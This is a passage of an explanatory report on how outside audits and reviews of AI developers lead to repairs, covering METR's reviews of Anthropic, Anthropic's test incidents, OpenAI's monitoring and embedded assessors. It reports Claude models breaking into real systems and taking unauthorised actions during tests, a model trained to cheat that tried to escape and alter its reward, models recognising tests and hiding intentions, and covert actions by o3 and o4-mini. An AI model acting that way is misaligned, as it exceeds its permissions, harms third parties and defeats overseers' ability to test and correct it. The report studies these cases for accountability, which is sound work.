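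IBM's result is the best argument for having an outside party repeat the test. After the first audit, IBM tested its new version on a similar set of images and announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The outside re-test found 17%. IBM used different images and settings, which may explain the gap without any misreporting, but customers who relied on its figure would have expected about a fifth of the errors the outside researchers found.

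### Public ratings: better grades or better documents?

Public ratings also name companies and grade them again later. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic again received the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, but a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The three earlier editions graded the same companies as follows.

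| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

Most grades rose between 2024 and 2025, but a higher grade is weak evidence of safer practice. The institute's list of indicators and the panel's membership both changed between editions, which probably contributed to Zhipu's move from D to F and back to D within a year. The panel also relies mainly on public documents and companies' questionnaire answers, so a company can improve its grade by disclosing something it already did.

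In 2025, for example, the institute credited OpenAI as the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Publication was useful because it let employees and outsiders criticise the rules. But the panel could not tell from the policy how OpenAI would treat an employee who raised a concern, which was disputed the following year.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the documents that set out AI companies' safety frameworks, scoring them on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if the company had implemented the measure in an exemplary way. In October 2024, Google DeepMind's score was twice Meta's. By July 2025, Meta was slightly ahead, with 22% to DeepMind's 20%. DeepMind replied that the scores did not take all its safety work into account.

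That is a fair objection, since a company can do more or less than it writes down. The hypothetical developer could raise its score by adding a page on filter testing to its framework while the filter still let 14% of prohibited requests through. But an auditor can hold a company to what it has written, so a better document can make a later audit stricter.

The scores are also so low that a company could improve a lot and still be far from adequate. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Not Safe?* describes an assessment of safety frameworks in which most firms met only 8% to 35% of criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. Raters could make their next editions more informative by scoring what a company has promised separately from what outsiders have checked.

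### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers who see confidential material can check the evidence behind a developer's documents. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

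This review appears to have changed what Anthropic did as well as what it wrote. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* quotes Anthropic's admission that its staff had misunderstood one another about whether training had taught the models to leave harmful information out of their written reasoning, and that this became clear only when METR asked about it. Anthropic added that working with METR had helped speed up some changes in its practices. Developers rarely credit an outside reviewer with exposing an internal fault, but nobody measured whether the changes made the models' reasoning more reliable.

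In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, which might have missed problems because the model could recognise when it was being tested. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that those tests did not catch. It recommended deeper investigation of test recognition and of reasoning that hides a model's intentions. METR said it was more confident in its assessment because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

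METR was harsher about another Anthropic report, from February 2026, on the risk that a model could automate research and development. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate, though it accepted the conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

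Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR reviewed the report again with those changes in mind. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. But it still recommended a bigger sample and more detailed answer options, and still thought the argument overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research before fully automating it. Fixing the count was a correction, while the corrective action would be a better survey next time.

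METR published both its original and updated reviews, and advised readers to start with the originals. Readers can therefore see the faults Anthropic fixed and the objections that remained. Anthropic could make the reviews even more useful by responding publicly to each recommendation, as platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic. The company still proposes the reviewers, but its management can no longer choose them alone.

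METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 used much more data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was a large part of the reason. METR's team had some disagreements, and Anthropic's redactions prevented it from publishing more detailed estimates.

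Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic could still show the details to a regulator. He also promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its own policy, with new safety and security measures. METR had measured a trend, not a breach of a rule, so its findings did not require Anthropic to act.

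### Anthropic's repairs after its test incidents

Anthropic's largest set of announced repairs followed security incidents. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests. A configuration error in an outside tester's environment had given the models internet access. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test.

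The second report was important for finding the cause. If the only problem had been an accidental internet connection, isolating the tests would have been enough. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the configuration error and not misaligned goals. By August 31, Anthropic had named a failure of operational security and two faults in the models in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026): motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

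ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026) describes how the test design contributed. Testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and in some cases a fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model that explained away the evidence that a website was real could therefore attack it while believing it was following instructions.

Anthropic announced several repairs:

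- A classifier, meaning a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious, blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- High-risk cyber tests run in more strongly isolated environments, and Anthropic has models try to break out of them to find weaknesses.
- Outside testers must check their environments beforehand and monitor the models throughout, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. They must also confirm whether the tasks are possible.
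- About 150 product engineers moved to security work.

The classifier and the isolation are strong repairs by the standards hospitals use. The rules for testers are weaker unless Anthropic checks that testers follow them.

Anthropic also tested part of its explanation by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model tried to escape its environment, attack other systems and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as dangerously. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused these particular incidents. Environments that reward cheating made up a far larger share of the training in this test than they normally do, and Anthropic says the incidents may have other causes.

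A review that began in April found faults in more than 10% of the training environments Anthropic was using. That figure could serve as a baseline for measuring improvement. If an outside reviewer later drew 300 environments at random and found faults in 12 of them (4%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 6%, and the share would clearly have fallen. The reviewer would have to use the same definition of a fault that Anthropic used.

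Anthropic stopped some work while it made these changes. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that it also paused some training, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

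But Anthropic itself decided when to restart. By August 31 it had resumed testing, though its full analysis was unfinished and a review by METR was still only planned. The new safeguards may have justified this, and delaying cyber tests has a downside, since developers use them to learn what a model can do before releasing it. Still, the people who judged whether resuming was safe were also under pressure to resume.

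### OpenAI's monitoring: patched but unverified

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI says it made fixes afterward, but as of October 22 the reviewers had not checked them. OpenAI had received what it needed to make repairs. The Straits Times reports that the reviewers gave it a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. Withholding security details is sensible, but keeping the redactions themselves secret is harder to defend, because readers then cannot tell how much is missing.

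A re-test would also have to account for changes to the system. The reviewers assessed it as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. If a later team found that the system caught more bad behaviour, the improvement could come from the repairs, the expansion or both. Repeating the original attacks on both a stored copy of the old system and the new one would help to separate these effects. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another, broader assessment of the monitoring but have not settled its scope. Verifying the earlier fixes would be an obvious part of it.

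### A measured drop in scheming

OpenAI has published one before-and-after measurement with an outside organisation, although it came from joint research and not from an audit. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes OpenAI's work with Apollo Research on "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

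A thirtyfold reduction is much larger than any that the studies of factories or workplaces found. But OpenAI warned that rare, serious failures remained and that the models may have become better at recognising tests. Apollo had also helped develop both the tests and the training, so someone with no part in either would be better placed to confirm the result.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

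In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the company's November 16 agreements are narrower. The table is based on the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; agreed models and periods only |
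| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, not a broad survey of the company's models |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal activity | Work intended mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

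The assessors will have access to material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models and training data. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the most important safety claims. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a longer follow-on assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

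However, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is where an auditor would normally start. Apollo will also be partly assessing its own work if OpenAI still uses the training method they developed together.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Each exception is understandable, but together they could cover a great deal. OpenAI did agree not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News'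 *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo can suggest employees to interview.

OpenAI's terms for publishing outside testers' findings have improved somewhat. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported these findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the GPT-5.6 Sol model. Under the November terms, Apollo will publish two reports of its own and may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which the reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring could not do that summer.

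The larger gap is that none of the terms thezvi quotes requires OpenAI to fix what the assessors find, set a deadline for repairs or let the assessors test them. OpenAI presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which leaves the company's own staff to make sure that repairs happen. Goodfire's findings will go straight to researchers who can act on them, so they may well lead to quick improvements. But outsiders would learn of those improvements only if Goodfire or OpenAI chose to describe them.

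As a simple addition, each final report could list its recommendations, and OpenAI could publish its response to each within a month. The same assessor could return later for a week or two to test the most important fixes.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

About six weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers and OpenAI disagree about why it dismissed them.

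Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an October 8 letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

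OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. OpenAI also repeated its commitment to outside assessors in the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces.

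Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and companies often keep such matters private for legitimate reasons. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could also be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing work they believed the company wanted them to do.

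Whoever is right, an employee who knows about a poor repair may keep quiet in future audits for fear of breaking a rule that nobody has explained. The November terms add to that risk. According to Boise State Public Radio, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but that is unlikely to reassure an employee who wants to remain anonymous.

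OpenAI could reduce this fear without giving up control of its secrets. It could publish a list of what staff may share with assessors, and give written reasons whenever it disciplines someone over contact with assessors. A confidential channel would also help if assessors could receive warnings through it without naming the sender.

### How far each case went

The table compares the cases by the steps they completed, including the joint research on scheming.

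| Case | What outsiders found | Cause identified? | What the developer changed | Independent check of the change | Published measure of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis, 2018–2019 | High error rates on darker-skinned women | Partly | New versions of the products | Yes, a re-test on the same photographs | Yes, error rates before and after |
| Public ratings of frontier developers | Low grades | No | Some new policies and frameworks | New grades each edition, mostly from documents | Grades only |
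| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Weak evidence and a miscounted answer | In one case, a misunderstanding among staff | Corrected text and some faster changes in practice | METR reviewed the revised text | None for the practices |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Unauthorised actions in a UK government test; Anthropic disclosed three others | Yes, in an initial analysis by Anthropic | New isolation, monitoring and rules for testers | A METR review, planned as of August 31 | None announced with the repairs |
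| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Several weaknesses | Not publicly | Patches, according to OpenAI | None as of October 22 | None in the press account of the review |
| OpenAI's and Apollo's research on scheming | Covert actions in tests | Partly | An experimental training method | No, because Apollo helped to develop the method | Yes, from 13% to 0.4% in one model |
| OpenAI's November 2026 agreements | Assessments at an early stage | Too early | Too early | No re-test of repairs in the quoted terms | Too early |
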